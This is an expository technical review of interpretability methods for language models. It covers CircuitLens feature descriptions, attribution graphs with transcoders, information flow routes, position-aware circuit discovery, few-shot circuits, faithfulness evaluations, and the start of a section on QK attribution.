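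Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, then read the texts and found that it does. This is a good test because knowing the answer could not have influenced their analysis. But they present only a few such cases and acknowledge that a more systematic study would provide stronger evidence.

### From 100 texts to one description

CircuitLens applies the formula to many texts for each feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues split text from the Pile, a public dataset, into sentences and ran Gemma-2-2B on 24 million tokens of it. They stored each feature's highest activation in every sentence.

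Most earlier methods take only the sentences with the strongest activations. If a feature has one dominant use and a few weaker uses, such a sample may contain only the dominant one. CircuitLens instead divides the activations into 20 bins by strength and draws 100 sentences, giving each sentence a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. A bin with 10,000 weak activations then has a total weight of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, and a bin with 10 strong ones has about 1.3. This makes the larger bin about twice as likely to supply the first sentence, instead of a thousand times as likely without the weights.

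For each sentence, CircuitLens computes the contribution of every pair of attention head and source token and keeps the outliers. It then masks everything except the activating token and the words that contributed strongly. A sentence about a woman in a white dress becomes "knee-length white dress", with "white" marked as the activating token and symbols in place of the masked words.

A feature also affects what the model writes next. To measure this, CircuitLens has the model continue the text from the activating token for up to 15 tokens and computes the feature's contribution to the logit of each new token y:

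contribution to y = zⱼ × (dⱼ · J · u_y)

Here zⱼ is the feature's activation, dⱼ is its decoder vector, and u_y is the output vector for token y. J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers for this one text, with the attention weights and other nonlinear steps frozen. Features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the output, and when they do, they usually affect only the next token. Features in later layers still mostly affect the next token, but some contribute to whole phrases.

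Next, CircuitLens groups the sentences by what activated the feature in them, and a language model describes each group from the masked patterns alone. CircuitLens instructs the model to treat the patterns first as plain strings, counting repeated words, punctuation and word endings, and only then to look for a shared meaning. The model can also reply that it found no concept. Finally, the model merges the group descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

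### Two features that activations alone do not explain

Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B activates on words that seem to have little in common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped the sentences containing these words. The words were somewhat similar within each group but still showed no general pattern.

The source tokens showed that each activating word referred to something the text had already mentioned or presented as known. In some sentences the contributing token was an earlier mention of the same thing, and in others it was a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". In "A dog came in, and the dog barked", a feature like this would be active at the second "dog" but not the first. A list of activating words can't show this pattern, because almost any noun can refer back to something.

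The output side matters more for feature 91 in layer 21, which is active on "on" and on certain verbs. In one example, the text ended with "shall be conducted on", the model continued with "the basis of the results", and the feature contributed to "the basis". In another, the text said that someone had proposed a new mechanism. The model began the next sentence with "The mechanism is based on", and the feature's activation on the earlier verb contributed to "based on".

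The activating words alone suggest a feature for prepositions and verbs used in scientific writing. When the output is also considered, the feature seems mainly to prepare a statement of what something is based on. This interpretation still rests on attribution, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues do not report removing the feature to see whether the model then chooses a different phrase.

### Grouping texts by what activated the feature

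A feature may respond to several unrelated things. To separate them, Golimblevskaia and colleagues group the texts that activate the feature by the causes of the activation. Another option is to group the texts by meaning, but they object that texts with similar meanings may activate a feature for different reasons.

Each text has a set of contributors, which can be of two kinds. Some are earlier transcoder features at the activating token. The others are attention heads, each recorded with the distance it reads from, such as "layer 5, head 3, two tokens back". CircuitLens drops any contributor that appears in too few of the texts and compares the remaining sets by their Jaccard similarity:

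similarity(A, B) = number of contributors in both sets / number of contributors in either set

If two texts have three contributors each and share two of them, they have four different contributors in total, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups texts that have enough close neighbours and leaves isolated texts out as outliers. It does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

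For example, feature 612 in layer 21 has three clusters. The texts in one are about anatomy, but the activating tokens are often common words such as "and", "our" and "in", so highlighting the activations would draw attention to words unrelated to anatomy. After "flexion in", the feature contributes to the model's output of "knee". The earlier features that contribute to this cluster include one for arms and other body parts and one for joints and bone disease. Another cluster contains expressions with dashes, and its contributors include a feature for the dash itself and one for tokens that follow a dash. The last cluster combines medical features with features for abbreviations and the "@" sign.

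The average number of clusters per feature is 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The low figure for layer 0 makes sense, because only one attention layer precedes its features, and most of them respond to single tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the high figure for layer 7 as a sign that many of its features have several meanings. Layer 12 has the largest share of features for which every text was an outlier.

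These averages depend on the clustering settings, so they are not a count of meanings. For example, one feature responds to colour words, mostly for clothes and containers. With a neighbourhood radius of 0.7, DBSCAN puts white clothes in one cluster and green or black containers in another, and leaves out white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock. With a radius of 0.8, it puts all these texts in one cluster, which gives a clearer description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used 0.7 and acknowledge that it often splits a single concept, so some of the 4.5 clusters per feature in layer 7 may be parts of the same concept.

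The opposite error is also possible. Three features with no clear meaning contributed to most of the texts for both the anatomy feature and the colour feature. The filter keeps them because it removes only rare contributors. If two texts have six contributors each and share only these three, their similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. If distance is one minus similarity, as is usual, a radius of 0.7 makes any two texts with a similarity of at least 0.3 neighbours. These two texts could therefore end up in the same cluster because of features that don't show what the texts have in common.

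### Comparison with activation-based descriptions

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens with activation-based descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and from MaxAct*, the older method they had compared with WeightLens. MaxAct* uses the 15 texts that most activate a feature. The scores come from *FADE* (2025), an evaluation framework by Puri, Jain and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CircuitLens.

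Two of its four measures are clarity and purity, which the evaluation of WeightLens also used. For responsiveness, a judging model rates how well real texts fit the description, and the score reflects how much more active the feature is on the texts that fit. For faithfulness, researchers strengthen, reverse or remove the feature while the model writes, and the judging model checks whether the described concept becomes more or less common in its output.

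For purity and responsiveness, the judging model rates each text 0, 1 or 2. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes the same measures, explains that the evaluation discards every text rated 1, so borderline texts do not affect these scores.

The table averages the results over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. The best possible score is 1.

| Method | Texts used | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
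|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens, all strengths | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens with WeightLens tokens | 24 million tokens, all strengths | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens, strongest only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens, strongest only | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | its own | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

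The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same data and kind of sampling. CircuitLens is much better on clarity, somewhat better on responsiveness and about equal on purity. Its descriptions are more likely to identify what will activate a feature, but hardly better at covering everything that does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also found far fewer features with extremely low clarity when using CircuitLens.

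On the smaller dataset, CircuitLens matches MaxAct* on clarity but scores lower on responsiveness and purity in all ten layers. The two methods differ both in how much text they use, by a factor of about a hundred, and in how they choose it, so this comparison cannot show which difference is responsible for the lower scores. Golimblevskaia and colleagues believe that sampling all activation strengths gives a truer picture of a feature. That is plausible, but testing it would require sampling all strengths from the larger dataset as well.

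### Does the improvement come from tracing context?

In the scores by layer, clarity tends to improve less where features depend more on context. We would expect the opposite if tracing context were the main reason for the improvement.

| Layer | Clarity, MaxAct* | Clarity, CircuitLens on the same data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
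| 15 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

The gain is largest in layer 0, where most features respond to single tokens. It is among the smallest in layer 12, where Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that most features are extremely context-dependent. The gain in layer 12 is substantial relative to the low starting score, but at a clarity of 0.27, many descriptions still fail to produce texts that activate the feature.

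Much of the gain in layer 0 probably has other causes. Masking removes distracting words even when only the activating token matters, and the instructions to look for repeated strings suit features that respond to single tokens. The number of examples may also contribute. CircuitLens usually draws 100 texts per feature, and *FADE* reports that descriptions improve with more examples and a more capable describing model. A control could use the same texts and instructions but mask everything except the activating token. Any advantage CircuitLens kept over this control would come from the source tokens.

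None of the four measures directly tests whether the source tokens were necessary. Clarity comes closest, because a description based on the wrong words would probably not produce texts that activate the feature. A more direct test would be to replace the source tokens in the original sentence and see whether the feature still activates, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues do not report doing this. The evidence for individual attributions is therefore mainly the formula and case studies such as the one on citations.

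### Why the faithfulness scores are so low

Every method scores close to zero on faithfulness, with at most 0.06 for any version of CircuitLens in any layer and at most 0.07 for the two older methods. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that other features have much the same effect as the one being tested. A transcoder feature also supplies only part of what one MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas the features of many sparse autoencoders describe the whole stream. Changing a single transcoder feature therefore seldom changes the text noticeably, even if the feature's description is correct.

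Later experiments give this explanation some support. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) studied cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. They kept only a limited number of feature activations per prompt and used KL divergence to measure how far the prediction moved from the original model's. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

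Chen and colleagues found that keeping 200 features instead of 50 lowered the divergence only from 0.81 to 0.76 when they chose features by perturbing each one separately, but from 0.91 to 0.52 when they ranked features with a gradient-based score. They attribute the first method's poor result to the transcoders' robustness to changes in single features.

They also looked for features that matter mainly in combination. If M is the amount of the original behaviour that a set of features restores, the synergy of features a and b is

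synergy(a, b) = M(a and b) − M(a) − M(b)

A positive value means that the two together restore more than the sum of what each restores alone. With 50 feature activations, taking synergy into account lowered the divergence from 0.91 to 0.82. Tests of single features are misleading both when features are redundant, so that one can replace another, and when they are synergistic, so that they have their full effect only together.

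The experiments in *ADAG* also suggest testing units in groups. Arora and colleagues group neurons that depend on similar input tokens and have similar effects on the output. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most of the groups to zero hardly changes this, but removing one group, which promotes the names of capitals, makes "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. This shows that a group of units can have a large effect that is correctly predicted from an automatically written label, though it doesn't test any of CircuitLens's descriptions.

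Besides redundancy, another possible explanation is that a description can fit what activates a feature and still be wrong about what the feature does. CircuitLens scores the same on faithfulness with and without the information about generated tokens. Either that information does not improve the descriptions, or the effects of single features are too small for this measure to detect an improvement. Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness for groups of features or whole circuits, which could help decide between these possibilities.

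### Cost and the choice of features

On one A100 data-centre GPU, storing the activations for 24 million tokens takes about 5 hours. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features takes about 8 hours, and following their effects on 15 generated tokens adds another 12. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 transcoder features each, or about 426,000 features. At these rates, analysing them all would take about 3,400 GPU-hours for the inputs alone and 8,500 with the outputs, excluding the time used by the model that writes the descriptions.

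Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone studying a single behaviour first select the features that matter for it, then describe only those. In the name task, 50 feature activations selected with the synergy correction preserved the behaviour as well as 75 selected without it, so a third fewer would need describing.

Another way to save effort is to do without transcoders. CircuitLens needs a trained transcoder for every layer and inherits the transcoders' approximation errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) showed that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This weakens the case that tracing context requires transcoders, although it does not show that single neurons are as easy to describe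 as transcoder features.

### Context that the method can miss

CircuitLens keeps only the head-token pairs whose contributions are outliers, which works well for features with a few clear causes. But some heads average over dozens of words, such as those in GPT-2's first layer that help a neuron distinguish British from American English. If fifty words each contribute a little, there may be no outliers. The masked text would then contain only the activating token, and the feature would seem not to depend on context.

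The masked text also shows only the word at each source position, not the information earlier heads have moved there. If an earlier head copies a person's name to the position of the verb that follows it, and a later head reads the name from that position, the pattern will contain the verb and may omit the name.

The formula takes the attention weights as given, so words that matter only by directing attention are missing from the masked text, and the describing model cannot include them in its description. For the feature that responds to things already mentioned, CircuitLens shows what a head copied from the earlier mention but not what made the head attend to that mention.

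Finally, each contribution covers only one step, from a source token through a head directly to the feature. Suppose a head in layer 5 moves information from "rowed" to "bank", an MLP in layer 8 uses it to produce a riverside feature, and a feature in layer 12 depends on that riverside feature. CircuitLens records the riverside feature as a contributor to the layer-12 feature at "bank", which helps with clustering. But the formula does not trace the riverside feature's activation back to "rowed", so "rowed" may be missing from the pattern even though the chain began with it.

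## Following context through several layers

A contribution is what one part of the network adds directly to what another part reads. A route is a chain of contributions that leads from a source token to a later state or to the output. For example, the layer-12 feature at "bank" may receive no direct contribution from "rowed", but a route through a riverside feature connects them.

Information can pass through intermediate tokens, and it can also change form. Ameisen and colleagues show that it sometimes has to change form. Suppose a feature at an equals sign should be active whenever two digits add up to 5, and attention heads with fixed weights bring it one contribution from each digit. If the combined input is high enough for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be high enough for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two sums use the same four contributions. Such a feature therefore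 can't recognise the total in one step. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9 as the last digits, and these activate features for totals ending in 5.

A prompt can also influence an answer through words the model has already written. If a word in the prompt influences the third word of an answer, and the third word influences the sixth, the prompt word indirectly influences the sixth. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues that methods that ignore this indirect influence credit the wrong parts of the prompt. Its method adds up the influence that reaches a word through all the words generated before it.

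### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the paths of influence that lead to a model's next token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. They prefer cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

Transcoders are never exact. The largest ones Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalised error of about 11.5% on an 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at every token and layer, equal to whatever the transcoder missed there. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same states as the original, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, this holds only for the prompt used to compute the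 corrections.

The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from feature i to a later feature j is

edge(i → j) = zᵢ × Σ eⱼ · (P_ℓ dᵢ,ℓ), over every layer ℓ that feature i writes to before feature j reads

Here zᵢ is feature i's activation, dᵢ,ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and eⱼ is feature j's encoder vector. The matrix P_ℓ carries a vector from layer ℓ at the source token to where feature j reads, through attention heads and the residual stream but not through other MLPs. With everything else frozen, the edges into a feature sum to its input, apart from a constant. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a route traced backwards stops at them.

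Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". The graph has separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". For instance, features for "Digital" lead to features that promote a D in the right place, which lead to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend, an effect the graph omits because its attention weights are frozen.

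They tested the graph for 36 + 59 by reversing the activations of groups of similar features. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit, while the features for the total's approximate size stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would predict 92. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size, but it was not precise enough to predict the new digit.

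### Pruning and error nodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other, over routes of one step, two steps and so on. For example, if a feature supplies half of an output token's input and "rowed" supplies 40% of that feature's input, this route gives "rowed" an influence of 0.2. By default, they keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two strong contributions that cancel each other can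 both survive.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines completeness as the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the tokens to the output without passing through an error node. If a route has three steps and error nodes supply a fifth of the input at each, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

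Short routes therefore help. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step route made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the model's computation.

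A transcoder can also get a higher replacement score by using more features. In the *Cross-Layer TopK* tests, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score because it used 452 active features per token, while the others were limited to 360.

Pruning lowers completeness. On another acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default graph, which had 55. Sometimes error nodes make a graph useless. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal back to those words.

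### From paths to individual heads

A single edge can combine many paths through attention. Between a feature in layer 3 and one in layer 10, information might cross from one token to the other in any layer, through any head, or in several hops. The matrix P_ℓ adds up all these paths:

P_ℓ = Σ over paths (product of the steps), where each step is either I or a(t, s) · W_OV for one head

The identity matrix I stands for staying in the residual stream. One backward pass gives the sum over all paths, but measuring how much each head carried requires separating the paths, and their number grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, a path between two neighbouring tokens has to cross once, in one of L layers, through one of 12 heads. In every other layer it has 13 options, which are to stay in the residual stream or to go through any of the 12 heads from its current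 token to itself. That makes 12L × 13^(L−1) paths, which is 12 for one layer, 312 for two and about 1.3 trillion for ten.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by adding features at every layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can contain a chain of heads. For a feature i at source s and a feature j at destination t in the next layer, the part of the edge that head h carries is

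share of head h = zᵢ zⱼ × a_h(t, s) × (vⱼ · W_OV,h vᵢ)

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' decoder vectors. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3. If one head has an attention weight of 0.4 and a dot product of 0.5, it carries 1.2 units. Another with a weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.1 carries 0.3. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and, if both features are at the same token, the residual connection.

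Kamath and colleagues used these shares on a text that contains "Aunt Sally" once and ends with another "Aunt". Many edges connected features at the first "Aunt" to features at "Sally", and most of them carried the same information, that the previous token was "Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges ran through the same few heads.

The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear. Without transcoders to replace the MLPs, the calculation has to use their gradients on that prompt, which may be hard to interpret or may not apply to other prompts. Kamath and colleagues also tried adding features to the attention layers while keeping transcoders for the MLPs, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Even with their chosen method, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens that would have shown how the model recognised the correct answer to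 a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended.

A single head's share may also be too small a unit of analysis. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments comparing features that could travel through a combination of heads with features restricted to one head each. The restricted version needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features looked less interpretable. This suggests that heads often work together, in which case several small shares may belong to one mechanism.

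### Information flow routes

A graph of features requires a trained dictionary for every layer. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) avoids this requirement by using token states as nodes, with attention heads, MLPs and the residual connection as edges. The method starts from the final state at the last token, keeps every edge into it whose importance exceeds a threshold such as 0.04, and does the same for each state it reaches. It needs only one run of the model.

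Importance measures how close a contribution z comes to the total y that it helps to form:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / sum of the proximities of all contributions to y

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of a vector's absolute entries. In the sentence about the crew, the three contributions to "bank" were (0.12, 0) from "The", (0.6, −0.8) from "crew" and (0.9, 1.2) from "rowed", for a total of (1.62, 0.4). Leaving aside the residual connection, their proximities are 0.12, 0 and 0.5. "Rowed" gets 81% of the importance, "The" gets 19%, and "crew" gets none because "rowed" cancels much of its contribution. Yet a feature with the encoder vector (0.6, −0.8) depends mainly on "crew", so following the largest part of a state can miss the route to a particular feature.

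Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by intervention. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes for this task included most of the heads in the known circuit, plus several that also appeared for prompts with three different names. These extra heads perform general functions, such as attending to the previous token, and subtracting one set of routes from the other removed them.

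Another task is to complete "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Earlier work used a contrast prompt with the starting year 1701, but the same heads were important there too, which makes sense because the end year still has to be later than 1701. They were less important when the contrast prompt started from 1700. The choice of contrast prompt can therefore affect which heads researchers find in an intervention study, whereas information flow routes do not require a contrast prompt.

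The method is also faster than an automated search by intervention, taking 5 seconds instead of 8 minutes for 50 examples of the task with names. That speed allowed Ferrando and Voita to study 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B, where they found that the important components depended strongly on whether the current token began a word or continued one. However, an edge for an MLP covers the whole block, so the routes show where information passed but not what the MLP did to it.

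### Circuits that distinguish between positions

Automated searches for circuits usually score each connection once for the whole prompt, so a head that matters at one token is included in the circuit at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two errors this causes. If a connection scores +5 at one token and −5 at another, the scores cancel and the search misses it. If a connection scores 0.1 at each of 100 tokens, its total of 10 ranks above a connection that scores 8 at the one token where it matters.

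Both errors are common. On the task with names in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking was repeated on different samples. Adding up many small scores instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different samples.

Haklay and colleagues score each connection separately for every pair of tokens. For each head, they estimate what would happen if the source's value (what the head copies), the source's key or the destination's query came from another prompt:

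effect ≈ (changed head output − original head output) · gradient of the result with respect to that output

Recomputing the softmax after changing a key or query allows the circuit, unlike an attribution graph, to include a token that matters only because it affects the attention weights.

Comparing positions across prompts is harder when the prompts differ in length. "The war" and "The Black Plague" have different numbers of tokens but can play the same role in a sentence. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject and the starting year, and combine scores within each span. A language model can create the labels. When it also had information about which tokens most affected the prediction, its labels produced circuits about as faithful as those based on human labels. But the method requires all prompts to contain the same spans in the same order.

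On the task with years, circuits that distinguished between positions had orders of magnitude fewer connections than circuits that did not, yet matched the model's predictions about as well. In the tests on Llama-3-8B, they also reached high agreement with the model at smaller sizes.

### How examples in a prompt influence one another

Few-shot prompting shows why the intermediate tokens matter. A prompt might list "France" followed by "Paris" and "Canada" followed by "Ottawa", then give a new country. The model has to work out the task and name the capital. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves through such prompts in Gemma-2 2B.

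They treated each input, each output and the separator before the answer as a position, and blocked connections between chosen positions. To block a connection, they took the keys and values that the later position reads from the earlier one and replaced them, in every layer and head, with those from a prompt of random words. Other positions could still read the original information.

They first allowed only the connections from each input to its own output, from each output to the final separator, and from the new input to that separator. In this simplest account, the model interprets each example separately and combines the results at the end. They then added connections between the inputs of different examples, between their outputs, or both, as each task required. The table gives the accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

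| Task | Full model | Examples processed separately | Selected circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 (no connections added) |

The selected circuits recovered at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on all five tasks. Each figure comes from only 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Bakalova and colleagues chose the circuits by their accuracy in this model, but the same circuits also recovered at least 90% in the 9B and 27B versions with ten examples, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection. For capitalisation, processing the examples separately did even worse in the larger models, with accuracies of 0.16 and 0.34.

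Examples exchange information mostly in the lower half of the network, and the final separator gathers information mostly in the middle and upper layers. To find out what information moved, Bakalova and colleagues replaced it with information from altered prompts. The model stayed accurate when the final separator received information from other country–capital pairs, so the particular names were not necessary. Accuracy fell sharply when the pairs were mismatched, such as "France" with "London". On the task with athletes, mismatched pairs did little harm, which suggests that the model needed only the information that the inputs were people and the outputs were sports. Connections between inputs mainly carried their type, for example that they were countries.

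The exchange mattered even more when examples were ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same present and past tense, so they fit both the past-tense task and the copying task. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model was right 95% of the time, but processing the examples separately lowered accuracy to 56%. A larger set of connections between examples, including some through separators, raised it to 90%.

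Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the clear examples were correcting the ambiguous ones or changing in response to them. They replaced the information the final separator received from one kind of example at a time.

| Source of the replacement | Replacing the ambiguous examples | Replacing the clear examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with only ambiguous examples | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Prompt with only clear examples | 0.94 | 0.46 |

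Accuracy was 0.90 without any replacement. The last figure in the table is the most informative, because accuracy halved even though the replacements were clear examples that identify the past-tense task. These replacements came from an entirely clear prompt, so the original clear examples must carry information from the ambiguous ones that helps override the copying task. A calculation limited to the final separator would attribute the effect to the clear examples and miss this earlier step.

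These circuits describe how information moves between positions, and each connection can include every layer and head. Bakalova and colleagues narrowed the circuits down to individual heads but did not interpret what the heads or the MLPs compute.

### How faithful the graphs are

Matching a model's accuracy is a limited test of a circuit, because the circuit can reproduce the model's right answers without reproducing its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), an automatically discovered circuit for the task with names agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts the model got right, but gave the same wrong answer on only 9.3% of those it got wrong. Searching with equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples raised agreement on errors to 44.2% but lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.4%. In another test, adding 63 rules that each specify a head and a position raised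 agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Much of what the smaller circuit left out therefore seems to be part of the model's mechanism, even though it wasn't needed to reproduce the correct answers.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that an attribution graph is guaranteed to match the model exactly because its error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss. The match is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. A harder test removes the error nodes and runs the transcoders in place of the MLPs. In this test, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

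Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small. It also compares a graph with a known mechanism. On the task with years, earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Some of the most influential transcoder features instead promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. The features might produce the right pattern together, or the transcoder might reach the answer differently from the model.

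*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that interventions on the original model provide a partly independent check on the substitute model, since a graph of the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not occur. Ameisen and colleagues ran such a check on 20 prompts. They removed every feature in turn and found that the resulting changes in later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned. But they froze the attention weights during the interventions, which makes the direct effect of one feature on the next almost certain to match the graph. The check therefore mainly tests whether the later steps also match, and it leaves out effects on attention.

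The local replacement model matches the original model less closely over longer routes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both, again with frozen attention. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences then compounded from layer to layer, and the effects diverged much more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are partly responsible. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence for a single step than for a route across many layers.

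### Long prompts

The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of that length. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token text has 235,000 active features, which form about 28 billion pairs.

Finding the edges into each node takes a backward pass, so researchers usually trace only part of the graph. The free software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) works on models with up to 14 billion parameters and lets users limit the number of nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the 7,500 most influential features. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced Gemma-2-2B as it wrote programs, kept at most 8,192 and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters (about a paragraph).

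Tracing can also use units larger than tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes each turn of a conversation with a single set of features. For one long conversation that ended in repetitive, broken output, pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. A subgraph selected by hand led from features for AI safety, nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns, through a feature for adversarial prompts, to the broken output. When the features instead came from single tokens and were combined afterwards, the trace led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which had no clear connection to the result. The route through the adversarial-prompt feature makes more sense, but that doesn't prove the model worked this way. Suppressing that feature and checking whether the output recovers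 would test this directly.

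## Why a head attends to one token and not another

An attribution graph shows what a head copied from a token, but not why the head attended to that token. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph for this prediction has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier name directly to the output. The edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model repeated that word and not another.

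A head's QK circuit determines which tokens it attends to. To explain why a head attends to a particular token, researchers have to find what in the states of the attending and attended tokens produced a high score, and why the other tokens scored lower.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The method that Kamath and colleagues call QK attribution relies on the score being bilinear. A sparse autoencoder writes the state at each token as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Substituting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

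score(t, s) = Σ zᵢ(t) zⱼ(s) × (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) / √d + terms that involve a bias or an error

Here zᵢ(t) is the activation of feature i at the destination, zⱼ(s) is the activation of feature j at the source, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their decoder vectors. Each term pairs a feature on the query side (the destination) with one on the key side (the source). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion. It separates the activations, which depend on the prompt and determine which pairs are present, from the factor in brackets, which depends only on the weights and determines which pairs can attract attention.

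If a query-side feature and a key-side feature have activations of 2 and 3, and the weights contribute a factor of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. Dividing the 3 between the two features would make little sense, so the method assigns credit only to the pair.

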